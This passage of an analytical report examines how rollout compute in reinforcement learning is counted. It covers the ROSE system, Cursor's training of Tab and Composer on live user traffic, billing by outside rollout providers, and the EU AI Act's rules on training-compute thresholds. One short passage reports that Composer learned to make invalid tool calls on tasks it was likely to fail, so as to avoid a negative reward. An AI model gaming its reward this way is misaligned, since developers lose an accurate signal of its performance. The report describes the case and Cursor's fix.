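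Neither source settles the share for a frontier model. Ord's curves come from frontier models, but they are few and cover only one kind of mathematics test. The chess experiments are much better controlled, but their setup is much less like frontier training. Their largest model has a billion parameters, their vocabulary has 81 tokens, and the highest budget in the search is about 3,000 times smaller than V3's pretraining. Shen and colleagues say that their numbers should not be used as quantitative predictions for language models. They repeated part of the work with a billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text and again found that pretraining loss predicted accuracy after reinforcement learning. They did not use that test to look for the best split between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

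The chess experiments also differ from frontier training in that all their compute serves a single skill. Epoch AI observes that much of the effort since o3 has gone into applying reinforcement learning to domains beyond maths and coding. Each new domain needs its own tasks and rollouts, so this expansion may drive spending at the frontier, and a developer could keep raising the RL share even if the returns within every domain were as poor as Ord estimates.

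## ROSE: rollouts on GPUs that are serving customers

As developers do more reinforcement learning, they need more machines to generate rollouts. A company that serves a model to customers already has many machines set up for inference, and some of their capacity is usually idle because the company needs enough for peak demand. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses this spare capacity to generate rollouts on GPUs that are also serving customers. Researchers from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and the Chinese technology company Alibaba released the paper in May 2026.

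### Three clusters and one inference engine

According to Gao and colleagues, many AI organisations have separate training, rollout and serving clusters. The training and rollout clusters are next to each other and exchange data over fast links. The serving cluster may be in another data centre, connected by Ethernet at 10 to 200 gigabits per second. Different teams run the reinforcement learning and serving machines, but they often develop a single inference engine together. This account comes from people who work with such systems, not from a survey of companies.

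Trainers borrow serving GPUs because rollouts take up most of the training time. Gao and colleagues profiled five training steps on 16 H800 GPUs with each of two open models. Qwen3-8B played FrozenLake, a grid game about reaching a goal without falling through the ice, and Qwen3-32B did household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. Both models acted over many turns and read the result of each action. Generating rollouts took over 70% of the elapsed time. The share varies with the workload. Gholipour and colleagues measured 49% in runs with fairly short answers and 58% with longer chains of reasoning.

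Demand for rollouts also varies between steps. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups whose rollouts all earn the same reward and keeps generating until it has enough useful groups. When Gao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way, the busiest step produced 5.7 times as many rollouts as the batch required. If the discarded rollouts were as long as the others, the trainer used about 18% of the tokens generated in that step, and generation accounted for about 65% of the step's FLOP. A rollout cluster large enough for such a step would be partly idle in most others, so it makes sense to borrow GPUs for the busiest steps.

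### How much serving capacity is idle

To estimate how much GPU capacity a serving cluster could spare for rollouts, Gao and colleagues replayed 24 hours of recorded production traffic to Qwen3-8B on eight H800s, keeping the original arrival times and prompt and answer lengths. The GPUs averaged 18.9% compute utilisation and 14.3% memory utilisation.

These averages come from a test on eight chips, not from a company's fleet, and they depend on the number of chips, since the same traffic on four would have kept each roughly twice as busy. The compute figure is also not comparable with the utilisation figures given earlier for training runs, because it measures how busy the chip's processing units are, and they can be busy while the chip achieves a much smaller fraction of its peak arithmetic speed.

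*ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, November 2026), a paper from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, provides evidence from a real fleet. The researchers took a week of request records for services running on 1,100 H20 cards and simulated each service giving up its cards after 60 seconds without a request. In the simulation, about 38% of the GPU time could go to other work. This is an upper bound, because the simulation assumes that the borrower always has work and that all of a service's machines fall idle together. The researchers also picked services with little traffic, so the busier parts of a fleet would have less to lend.

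The 38% figure holds if the customers' model can resume serving in about five seconds. If the company had to reload it from disk, which takes about four minutes, under 8% of the GPU time would be available, because using more would make too many customers wait too long. Traffic can also jump within seconds. In one five-minute window of a Microsoft serving trace, the busiest second had 4.2 times the average load. ROSE therefore keeps the customers' model loaded all the time and fits rollouts in around it.

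### How ROSE fits the two workloads together

The first of ROSE's three components runs on each borrowed GPU and divides that GPU's memory and computing time between the customers' model and the policy.

Both models stay in GPU memory during rollouts, and they compete mainly for KV cache space. Each model has its own range of memory addresses, but both ranges use the same pool of physical memory, so ROSE can move memory between them in small pages without restarting either model. It keeps some of the GPU's memory, for example 20%, in reserve for customer requests. When those requests start to use the reserve, ROSE immediately halves the space allowed for rollouts, aborts the rollouts that no longer fit and sends them to other GPUs. It does not increase the rollout space again until the next training step.

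Only one of the two models computes at any moment, and customers have priority. The operator sets targets for the wait before an answer's first token and for the time per token after that. Before running any rollout work, ROSE calculates how much longer each waiting customer request can be delayed:

slack = arrival time + target wait − current time − predicted time to read the prompt

Suppose the target is 500 milliseconds, a request arrived 100 milliseconds ago, and reading its prompt will take 250. That leaves 150 milliseconds of slack. ROSE finds the smallest slack among the waiting requests and runs rollout work only if it fits in that time. It uses a similar calculation to protect the time per token. To keep each piece of rollout work short, ROSE reads long rollout prompts in chunks of, for example, 512 tokens. Rollouts can tolerate these interruptions because a training step lasts minutes.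 If a rollout makes no progress for about two seconds, it moves to another GPU.

The second component sends the new weights to the serving cluster after each training step. Sending a whole model between data centres can take minutes, but Gao and colleagues found that over 95% of the weights stayed exactly the same from one step to the next. ROSE therefore sends only the changes and their positions, and each serving GPU adds them to the copy it already has. The trainer uploads the changes to a relay, and each GPU downloads those for the part of the model it runs, so GPUs can join or drop out between steps. With this compression, updating Qwen3-32B took 21 seconds instead of 96 over a 200-gigabit link, and 89 seconds instead of 584 over a 1-gigabit link.

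The third component, a scheduler, fills the dedicated rollout GPUs up to a limit, such as 16 rollouts each, and sends the overflow to serving GPUs. It chooses again at every turn of a task, preferring the GPU that handled the previous turn because that GPU probably still has the earlier text in its cache. A rollout can therefore start on a dedicated GPU, move to a serving GPU and return to the first GPU to finish.

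### Test results

For the 8-billion-parameter model, Gao and colleagues dedicated 8 GPUs to rollouts and 8 to training, and let ROSE borrow up to 16 serving GPUs. For the 32-billion-parameter model, they dedicated 16 to rollouts and 32 to training, and let ROSE borrow up to 64. The serving GPUs ran older Qwen2.5 models of similar size, which answered a replay of the Microsoft traffic rather than requests from real customers.

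The ROSE paper compared ROSE with ROLL, the training framework that ROSE extends, and AReaL, which is fully asynchronous. ROLL and AReaL had only the dedicated GPUs.

| Comparison system | ROSE's average throughput, 8B model | ROSE's average throughput, 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| ROLL with GRPO | 1.31 times | 1.46 times |
| ROLL with DAPO | 1.42 times | 3.31 times |
| AReaL | 1.44 times | 2.69 times |

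ROSE could use up to twice as many GPUs as the other systems for the smaller model and 2.3 times as many for the larger one. The table therefore shows what a company gains by borrowing GPUs it already has, not by getting more work out of each GPU. In a separate comparison with two systems that add temporary GPUs for rollouts, ROSE generated rollouts 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast.

Another test allows a rough estimate of the share of generation that moved to the serving cluster. With eight dedicated rollout GPUs for the 8B model, adding 16 serving GPUs made the rollout phase 1.69 times as fast. If the dedicated GPUs kept working at their old speed, they generated 1 ÷ 1.69, or 59%, of the rollouts, and the serving GPUs generated the other 41%. The serving share would be lower if the dedicated GPUs sped up once they had less load.

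ROSE met its service targets in the main experiments. For the smaller pair of models, the 99th-percentile wait for the first token was 338 milliseconds, against a target of 500, and the 99th-percentile time per token was 136 milliseconds, against a target of 150. Customers got slightly slower responses than on a different serving system that ran no rollouts, which achieved 315 and 118 milliseconds on the same traffic. The safety margin is also small. When Gao and colleagues doubled the traffic, the time per token rose to 150.1 milliseconds, just over the target, and rollouts took 15% longer.

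It is less clear whether the approach would work for the largest models. Shi and colleagues calculate that a 373-gigabyte model spread over eight 141-gigabyte GPUs would take up a third of their memory, leaving less for the cache of the model serving customers. ROSE's largest test model was far smaller, at about 64 gigabytes in 16-bit format.

### Other systems, and what runs in production

ModelLess avoids the memory problem by giving a whole group of GPUs to one model at a time. When a model serving customers has been idle long enough, its weights move to the machine's main memory and another model takes over the GPUs. When a customer request arrives, the second model frees the GPUs and the first returns. For a large model, the return takes about four seconds, plus the time needed to free the GPUs. Rollouts have priority over batch jobs but not over customer requests.

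*RLBoost* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) generates rollouts on machines that the owner can take back at any time, such as discounted "spot" cloud machines or spare ones in a production cluster. It saves each token as it arrives, so if a machine is taken back, another can continue the answer. By the paper's estimates, a GPU costs $2.66 an hour in a spot machine and $10.47 in a reserved training machine. Compared with using reserved machines alone, adding spot machines raised throughput by a factor of 1.51 to 1.97 and produced 28–49% more training tokens per dollar.

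*AREAL-HEX* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses separate pools of GPUs for rollouts and training, neither of which serves customers. It generates rollouts on H20s, which are slower at arithmetic than H800s but have more memory bandwidth, and trains on H800s. Generating a token was about 2.7 times cheaper on the H20, while training on one was about 3.1 times cheaper on the H800. At equal cost, the mixed cluster achieved up to 1.5 times the throughput of H800s alone. A developer may therefore buy chips suited to inference to train a model, so the type of chip is poor evidence of its purpose.

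| System | Source of rollout capacity | Shares GPUs with a customers' model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSE | Serving cluster | Yes, with both models loaded | Tests on up to 112 GPUs with replayed customer traffic |
| ModelLess | Serving cluster | Yes, in turns | Prototype on one eight-GPU machine, with rollouts not yet tested end to end |
| RLBoost | Spot or spare machines | No | Tests with replayed records of spot availability |
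| AReaL-Hex | Separate pool of cheaper GPUs | No | Tests on 24 to 56 GPUs |

None of these papers reports using its system in production, but parts of the setting are real. Gao and colleagues chose Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B because 40% of the agent-training jobs on their cluster use the first and 19% use the second. Shi and colleagues list rollouts among the products that inference platforms sell, alongside live endpoints and batch processing, though on separate machines. A platform may therefore already record rollouts as inference sales, even if no GPU is shared.

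### Two kinds of work in one GPU-hour

Suppose a serving GPU running ROSE spends 15 minutes of an hour on customer requests and 30 on rollouts, and is idle for the other 15. Counting by location treats the whole hour as customer inference, because the GPU is in the serving cluster. The training total can omit the 30 minutes of rollouts without anyone intending to mislead, since the serving team correctly reports that its GPUs ran inference software and the training team correctly reports the hours of its own machines. Adding the serving cluster's hours to the training total would wrongly count customer requests as training.

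Splitting the GPU-hour by purpose requires a rule for idle time. Rollouts account for two thirds of the hour if the company divides it in proportion to use, and half if it assigns all idle time to customers. The company could also argue that rollouts account for none of it, because it would have paid for the GPU anyway. That may be a reasonable way to judge the extra cost of training, but it doesn't measure the compute that training used.

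FLOP are easier to separate. The operator can multiply the tokens each model processed by twice that model's active parameters to get separate totals for customers and rollouts. This requires token logs for each model but no rule about idle time. ModelLess makes GPU-hours easy to separate too, because only one model occupies the GPUs at a time and the platform bills each service for the time it occupies them.

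How much a count by location misses depends on the training method. By a rough estimate, serving GPUs generated 41% of the rollouts. If the trainer uses every token once, generation is a quarter of the reinforcement learning FLOP, and the count would miss about 10% of the total. If the trainer uses only 18% of the tokens, as in the busiest DAPO step, the count would miss about 27%.

A model that borrows idle GPUs can account for nearly all the GPU time used on a serving machine. Shi and colleagues ran a lightly used customer service on half of an eight-GPU machine for four hours, and lent all eight GPUs to another model whenever the service was idle. According to their logs, the GPUs were computing for 51.5% of the available time, compared with 1.0% for the customer service alone. The borrowing model was doing batch inference in this test, but the system's design also allows rollouts to use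 idle GPUs.

### How an operator can still identify rollouts

Rollouts on a serving GPU use a different model from the one that answers customers. In ROSE, the policy has its own address for receiving requests, so the operator can log its tokens separately. Each borrowed GPU also works for only one training job at a time, so the operator can trace the rollouts to a particular run. But if a company is training the next version of the model it serves, the two models may be hard to tell apart from outside the software, because they may have the same size and architecture and differ only in their weights.

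The policy's weights also usually change far more often than those of a model that serves customers. In ROSE's tests, a rollout phase took about 8 minutes for the smaller model and 16 for the larger one, with new weights after each training step. RLBoost records the version on each rollout machine because it sends requests only to machines with the latest weights. ModelLess accepts weights directly from a trainer only for jobs in the category that includes rollouts. ROSE sends only the changed weights, which makes the updates harder to recognise by the volume of network traffic, but they still arrive at every step.

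The most direct evidence that an output is a rollout is that it goes back to the trainer with its score instead of to a customer. The trainer also sends requests for many attempts at the same task, 16 in ROSE's tests. Repeated attempts alone are not enough to identify training, because a developer may also sample a model many times to evaluate it. Confirming that the trainer used the attempts to update the weights requires logs from both the training system and the serving cluster.

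## Cursor Composer: live user traffic and bought-in inference as rollouts

When rollouts run on a GPU normally used for serving, each token still belongs either to a customer's request or to a training job. Cursor, a maker of coding tools, trains models on the answers it gives customers and has bought rollouts from another company, and both practices are harder to classify. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026), and the product was renamed Grok Build in November (Bonifacic, 2026). Cursor's descriptions of the training discussed below predate the sale.

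### Training on users' reactions

Cursor first trained this way with Tab, a small model that suggests the next edit while a programmer types. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, report that it handled over 400 million requests a day. Users supplied the reward by accepting or rejecting suggestions. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is:

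0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. Each update needed users' reactions to the latest version, so Cursor had to deploy each new version before training the next. Deploying a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours. The final model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions probably hardly changed, and the gain came from showing fewer unwanted ones.

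Composer is a larger model that works as an agent, editing files and running commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar cycle for it. Cursor serves one version of the model, collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with it, turns the users' responses into rewards, and uses those to update the weights. It then tests the new version for regressions and deploys it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours.

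Cursor has not published the full reward, but it did publish results for Composer 1.5 from an A/B test, which compares two versions on live users. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues do not give the number of users or the margin of error.

Live traffic supplements ordinary rollouts as a finishing stage for Composer. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano explained that the model has to be good already, or people won't use it and give feedback. Training on live traffic is also inefficient, because each step needs a lot of data and GPUs sit idle while it arrives. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, added that a simulated task can have 16 or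 128 attempts, while a real request has only one. This rules out GRPO's comparison within a group.

Cursor also can't train on all its traffic. Its Privacy Mode excludes a customer's code from training, and Cursor turns it on by default for Enterprise teams.

### Three ways to count a customer's answer

Suppose a cycle uses one billion tokens and the model has 32 billion active parameters, as Composer 2 does. At two operations per parameter per token, answering customers takes 6.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Training once on every token takes three times as much, or 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

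| What counts as training | FLOP per cycle |
|---|---|
| All of it | 2.6 × 10²⁰ |
| None of it | 0 |
| Only the extra cost | 1.9 × 10²⁰ |

Customers asked for the answers and paid for them, which is a good reason to count the answers as inference. At the list price in Cursor's *Composer 2.5*, $2.50 per million output tokens, a billion output tokens bring in $2,500. But no customer requested the gradient steps, so the same reason doesn't apply to them. If none of the compute counted as training, a model whose weights change every five hours would have no training compute after its launch.

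The argument for counting all of it is that the answers serve the same purpose as simulated rollouts. Cursor needs responses to the current version of the model, so deploying that version is a step in the training method as well as a service. The answers are therefore generated partly for training, unlike old customer logs that a developer finds a use for years later.

However, Cursor would have answered those customers anyway. Counting the answers as training would also count the same computation twice if Cursor included it in an inference total. The word "all" also needs a limit. If Cursor trained on one in ten of the tokens it served, counting every served token as part of a rollout would make generation 77% of the reinforcement learning total, even though nine in ten of those tokens were not used in the update.

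Discarded answers make that limit harder to define. Cursor at first excluded answers with invalid tool calls from training. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. The rule for discarding answers had affected the model, even though the discarded answers never reached the trainer. Cursor fixed the problem by training on answers with invalid calls as negative examples.

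Counting only the extra compute means counting what Cursor would not have computed if it had served the same customers without training on their reactions. This includes gradient steps, any compute for calculating rewards, and tests of each new version. It is the best of the three methods for a training total because it covers only the arithmetic done for training. It also gives a sensible result for a system like ROSE, where rollouts on idle serving GPUs count in full because the chips would not otherwise have done that arithmetic.

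The drawback is that a developer can lower its training total by replacing simulated rollouts with live ones. In the example, the total would be 25% lower for the same number of training tokens. Reporting customer tokens in a separate "trained on" category would keep that change visible.

The amount in dispute is fairly small at this scale. If Cursor ran the five-hour cycle continuously for a year, generating the customers' answers would take 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP for every billion tokens per cycle, or about 3% of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining compute.

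### Rollouts from an outside provider

Composer 2's main reinforcement learning run used simulated coding sessions. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) by Cursor's research team, Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, and trained it further on code before the reinforcement learning. Cursor ran the trainer, and Fireworks ran the inference.

As in ROSE, the trainer sent only the changed weights after each step. Inference clusters in the United States and Europe downloaded them from shared online storage, with no direct connection to the training cluster. In an example from Fireworks' *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think*, the changes averaged 20.3 gibibytes, compared with 1,024 for a full copy of the model. Cassano said the run used four clusters, and that Cursor also borrowed GPUs serving Composer 1.5 when few people were using it. Cursor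 was therefore sharing serving capacity with rollouts in production before the ROSE paper appeared.

Fireworks and Cursor give different impressions of how much of the work was inference. Fireworks' *RL Rollouts at Frontier Speed & Scale*, a page advertising the service, puts reinforcement learning at about 80% inference, citing a share of elapsed time in synchronous systems. Cursor's Cassano called it a myth that inference needs far more compute than training. He reasoned that an efficient system should need one inference GPU for every three training GPUs, or 25% of the total, because training on a token takes three times as much arithmetic as generating it.

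His figure is a theoretical best case, in which generation uses the chips as efficiently as training does. Neither company has published the actual split for Composer 2. If all the rollouts ran outside the training cluster and the trainer used each token once, a count by location would leave out about a quarter of the reinforcement learning FLOP.

A count based on invoices could also miss rollout compute. Fireworks describes the arrangement for customers with their own trainer as "still a normal inference deployment" with a few additions for reinforcement learning. It also invites customers to share capacity between rollouts, production inference and training, so one purchase can cover all three. Baseten's *Optimizing delta weight syncs for managed rollouts* describes a competing service in which the customer likewise controls the trainer and Baseten runs the rollouts.

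Providers charge for this work in different units. According to Fireworks' *Multi-turn cost comparison*, Fireworks bills dedicated machines by GPU-hour, while Tinker, a training service from the AI company Thinking Machines, bills by token. OpenAI charges for training time, including the time spent producing samples, according to its *Billing guide for the reinforcement fine-tuning API*.

| Service | Unit | Where the rollouts appear on the bill |
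|---|---|---|
| Fireworks dedicated machines | GPU-hours | Under an inference deployment |
| Tinker | Tokens | Under sampling and prefill |
| OpenAI reinforcement fine-tuning | Training time | Within the training charge |

Cursor has not published its contract with Fireworks. A developer that classifies its spending by type of invoice would record the same rollouts as inference if it used either of the first two services and as training if it used the third.

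### A worked bill from Tinker

Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists separate prices per million tokens for Kimi-K2.6, a later model in the family Cursor used: $2.205 for prefill, $5.49 for sampling and $4.84 for training.

Take 1,000 tasks with 16 attempts each, for 16,000 rollouts. Each has a 1,000-token prompt and an 8,000-token answer, and the trainer processes every prompt and answer once. Without cache discounts, the bill is:

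| Charge | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 16 million | $35 |
| Sampling | 128 million | $703 |
| Training | 144 million | $697 |
| Total | | $1,435 |

Prefill and sampling make up 51% of the cost but only about a third of the FLOP. Tinker trains only a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter. The original weights stay fixed and need no gradients of their own, so training takes about four operations per parameter per token instead of six. At six, prefill and sampling would be about a quarter of the FLOP.

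Prefill and sampling's share of the cost can change even when the rollouts don't. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) reported that Tinker would raise its prefill and sampling prices by about 50% and its training prices by about 10% in July 2026. Before that increase, prefill and sampling would have been about 44% of this run's bill. Tinker also sells a version of Kimi-K2.6 for texts of up to 128,000 tokens, with the same sampling price but a training price of $15.40. On that version, the same run would cost $2,956, and prefill and sampling would be 25% of it.

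Agents produce a more lopsided bill because they reread their history at every turn. Consider a 50-turn rollout that starts with a 5,000-token prompt and adds 500 tokens per turn, 300 of them written by the model. Over the whole rollout, the prompts add up to:

50 × 5,000 + 500 × (50 × 49 ÷ 2) = 862,500 tokens

Only 29,500 of these tokens are new. If the rest are read from the cache, at Tinker's discounted price of $0.441 per million, the rollout costs about 66 cents including training. Prefill and sampling account for 78% of that cost, but their share of the FLOP is still about a third. More than half the cost is for reading cached text, which takes very little arithmetic.

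Tinker's billing categories also don't match a count by operation. Tinker charges the training price for a forward pass that the training software requests, even if no gradient follows. Comparing every rollout in the first example with a reference model computes no gradient, but it could add another $697 under "training".

The token counts are useful for estimating compute, but the dollar amounts are a poor measure of it. At two operations per active parameter for each token, generating the first example's 144 million tokens with 32 billion active parameters takes 9.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A developer can calculate this without knowing which chips Tinker used or for how long. A developer billed for GPU-hours by Fireworks would need to know the chips' peak speed and utilisation, or keep its own token logs.

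### Who holds the records

Cursor holds most of the evidence on live traffic. Its *Data Use & Privacy Overview* says that with Privacy Mode off, outside inference providers may store inputs and outputs temporarily and delete them after use. A customer can see that Privacy Mode is off, but this shows only that Cursor may train on the data.

Showing that a particular answer was used to update Composer would require three records from Cursor. The first would identify the answer and the version of Composer that wrote it, and the second would give the reward calculated from the user's reaction. The third, the trainer's log, would show that a batch containing the answer and its reward produced new weights. Frequent releases are weaker evidence because they show that the model is changing but not which answers changed it.

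When rollouts are bought in, two companies each hold part of the evidence. Fireworks can log the requests, the compute used and each delivery of new weights, which arrived every 5 to 15 minutes during the Composer 2 run. Cursor has the rewards and the trainer's logs.

Fireworks could also recognise the rollouts because it had to return routing data, which someone who only wants working code doesn't need. Composer 2 is a mixture-of-experts model, so a router selects the parameters used for each token. The inference engine sent the router's choices back with the output so that the trainer could use the same ones.

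New weights and unusual outputs do not prove that a given rollout changed the model. Cursor also sent new weights to separate deployments for evaluation. The crash-recovery files saved by its trainer are better evidence. They contained rollouts, their advantages and the policy versions that generated them. An auditor could match these rollouts to Fireworks' request logs, then check the trainer's log to confirm that an update had used them.

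Thinking Machines runs both sampling and training on Tinker, so it could in principle match the tokens itself. Customers may find this harder because, according to Huynh, Tinker does not attribute costs to individual runs, and customers need to track tokens for each experiment themselves. Without such a log, a developer would know how much sampling it had bought but not how much was for training.

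Cursor now has access to SpaceX's GPUs. If it generates rollouts there, no outside provider will have an invoice or a request log to compare with Cursor's records.

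## The European Union's rule for counting training compute

A company that generates its own rollouts may hold the only records of them, and the compute total it reports depends on the counting rule it applies. In the European Union, that rule can affect whether the company faces stricter duties. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The company that puts the model on the market (its provider) must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

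The Act has only a few words on how to count training compute. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives fuller instructions. The Commission enforces this part of the Act and intends to base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind providers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

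### Two definitions

Paragraph 118 of the annex defines training compute in two ways. For a model without systemic risk, it is the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". For a model with systemic risk, and for deciding whether a model has it, it is the cumulative compute used to train the model. The first definition applies to questions such as whether a model is general-purpose, for which the Commission's rough test is 10²³ FLOP and the ability to generate language, images or video. The second applies to the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold.

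The first definition resembles counting by operation but may cover more. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, uses almost the same phrase. It includes any computation that creates inputs for a gradient update and depends on the model's current state, and gives reinforcement learning loops as an example. The study does not state the Commission's position, although the centre's pool of outside experts also advised on the guidelines.

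Paragraph 119 quotes recital 111 to define "cumulative". Recitals form the Act's preamble and help to interpret the Act. This one covers activities and methods "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission gives no complete list, because methods change too quickly. As a general rule, it wants providers to count all compute that "contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities".

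### Whether rollouts count

The annex doesn't mention rollouts or reinforcement learning, and paragraph 120 comes closest to covering them. If a provider trains a model on synthetic data (data that a model has generated) that is not publicly accessible, the provider should count the forward passes that generated the data, including those for data it later discarded. In the Commission's example, a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. It should count all 100, because it could not have selected the best 10 without generating all 100.

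Rollouts fit this description well. A model generates them with forward passes, the trainer uses them to update the model, and they usually stay inside the company. The rule on discarded data also suits reinforcement learning, because a developer can't tell whether a group of rollouts carries a training signal until it has generated them.

The main argument against this reading is that "synthetic data" usually means a dataset prepared before training, whereas the policy generates rollouts during training. Erben and colleagues make this distinction. They would count the compute used to generate data that depends on the current state of the model in training, but not the compute used to generate data that a developer could store and reuse for another model. Under their definitions, rollouts are not synthetic data, but the compute used to generate them still counts. Their clearest example is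 AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing a move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP of search, and training on that move took about 10¹¹ FLOP, so counting only the training passes would omit 99.8% of the total.

A provider therefore gains little by arguing that rollouts are not synthetic data. The general rule in paragraph 119 would still cover them, because developers generate them to make the model more capable. The annex's exclusions also support counting rollouts. The Commission evidently had reinforcement learning in mind, because it excluded the training of value functions and reward models, which developers use in that method, but it did not exclude rollouts. An explicit sentence about rollouts would be better, and a court could disagree, but counting them is the much stronger reading.

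Paragraph 120 also closes a gap in the approach that Erben and colleagues propose. In direct preference optimisation, a model trains on pairs of better and worse answers. If the model generated those answers before training began, Erben and colleagues treat them as reusable data and exclude the compute used to generate them. A developer could then lower its total by generating rollouts beforehand. Under the annex, that compute counts whether the rollouts are generated before or during training.

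It is harder to tell whether the compute used to answer customers counts. The answers on which Cursor trains Composer are private text generated by a model, so paragraph 120, read literally, covers them. They also contributed to the model's capabilities, as the general rule requires. But the recital covers activities *intended* to enhance capabilities, and Cursor would have answered its customers anyway. The recital is also limited to compute used before deployment, and Cursor's training cycle runs after the product's launch, though each cycle precedes the release of the next version. The annex does not settle which of these facts should decide whether the compute counts.

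### A model near the threshold

Take a model with 100 billion active parameters that a developer pretrains on 15 trillion tokens. In reinforcement learning, it writes 8 trillion tokens of rollouts, and the trainer uses 1 trillion of them. At two operations per parameter for each token generated and six for each token trained on, the totals are:

| Work | Tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 15 trillion | 9.0 × 10²⁴ |
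| Training on rollouts | 1 trillion | 0.6 × 10²⁴ |
| **Total without generation** | | **9.6 × 10²⁴** |
| Generating rollouts | 8 trillion | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
| **Total with generation** | | **1.12 × 10²⁵** |

The model exceeds the threshold only if generation is counted. Reinforcement learning makes up 20% of the full total, in line with the best shares in the chess experiments. But the reinforcement learning run is much larger than those DeepSeek described in early 2025. R1-Zero generated an estimated 35 billion tokens, less than 0.5% of the number in this run.

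The result holds even if the trainer uses more of the tokens. If it uses 1 trillion, the total passes 10²⁵ once the generator has produced more than 2 trillion. The result depends more on how close the rest of the compute is to the threshold. Leaving out 8 trillion generated tokens changes this model's classification only if everything else adds up to between 8.4 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. Erben and colleagues estimate that Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model from Meta, used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which puts it over the threshold with or without any rollouts.

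### Formulas made for pretraining

The annex has two ways of estimating compute from a model's design. One is the formula 6PD, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The Commission gives it as an approximation for some models that use all their parameters on every token, and Erben and colleagues extend it to other models by counting only active parameters. If D is the 16 trillion tokens that the trainer processed, the formula gives 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which excludes the compute used for generation.

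The other method is more general, but its wording and its formula differ. The Commission's wording multiplies the number of *full* passes, each a forward pass plus a backward pass, by the operations in a full pass. The formula printed below it multiplies the number of *forward* passes by the operations in a full pass. The two give the same result in pretraining, where a backward pass follows every forward pass, but generating rollouts takes only forward passes. Counted per token, the example has 16 trillion full passes and 24 trillion forward passes. The wording therefore gives 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while the formula gives 1.44 × 10²⁵ FLOP because it includes backward passes for 8 trillion tokens that had only a forward pass.

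| Method | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 6PD, or full passes × cost of a full pass | 6P × 16 trillion | 9.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Forward passes × cost of a full pass | 6P × 24 trillion | 1.44 × 10²⁵ |
| Separate costs for training and generation | 6P × 16 trillion + 2P × 8 trillion | 1.12 × 10²⁵ |

Providers may use any method that is accurate enough, including the one in the last row. They would also need to add any reference passes and the compute used to score the rollouts. But a provider that takes 6PD from the annex will probably leave out generation without noticing.

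The annex also allows providers to estimate compute from chip-time, as Epoch AI's hardware method does. The estimate can include rollouts, since the formula isn't limited to the training cluster, but the provider needs a separate utilisation figure for the generator. On H800 chips at 5% utilisation, generating the 8 trillion tokens would take about 9 million GPU-hours. If the provider applied a training utilisation of 40% to those hours, the formula would give 1.28 × 10²⁵ FLOP for generation alone and 2.24 × 10²⁵ for the whole model, which is twice the correct total.

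The hardware method is less practical on shared and rented machines. Erben and colleagues point out that utilisation cannot be measured separately for several processes on one GPU. A serving GPU running ROSE is shared in this way. The method also works poorly for hardware the developer does not control. In both cases, counting tokens is better.

### The 30% margin

Under paragraph 123, a provider's estimate should be accurate, in its best judgement, to within 30% of the figure it reports. In the example, a provider that left out generation would report 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The full total is 17% higher, which is within the margin, and the provider may choose any method, so it could argue that it has met the Commission's standard.

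This argument is a plausible reading of one sentence, but it ignores the Commission's reason for the margin, which is that precise estimates can be difficult, for instance before training is complete. A provider that knows its generator produced 8 trillion tokens has no such difficulty, and a total that leaves them out is not its best judgement. If providers could use the margin for known omissions, they could ignore paragraph 120 whenever generation made up less than about 23% of the true total. The Commission also expects providers to document their assumptions and uncertainties, so one that leaves out rollouts should at least have to record the omission.

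The annex has no rule for estimates whose margin of error spans the threshold. For example, an estimate of 9.6 × 10²⁴ with a 30% error could mean a true figure of up to 1.25 × 10²⁵. A cautious provider would notify the Commission and explain the uncertainty.

Erben and colleagues would have allowed a different kind of leeway by exempting operations from detailed tracking if together they used less than 20% of training compute, unless the regulator asked about them. Generation is 14% of the total in the example, so it could qualify for the exemption even though their definition includes reinforcement learning loops. They reasoned that an error of a fifth matters little because thresholds work on a scale of factors of ten. That is true for most models, but not for one whose total is just below the threshold. The Commission did not adopt the exemption.

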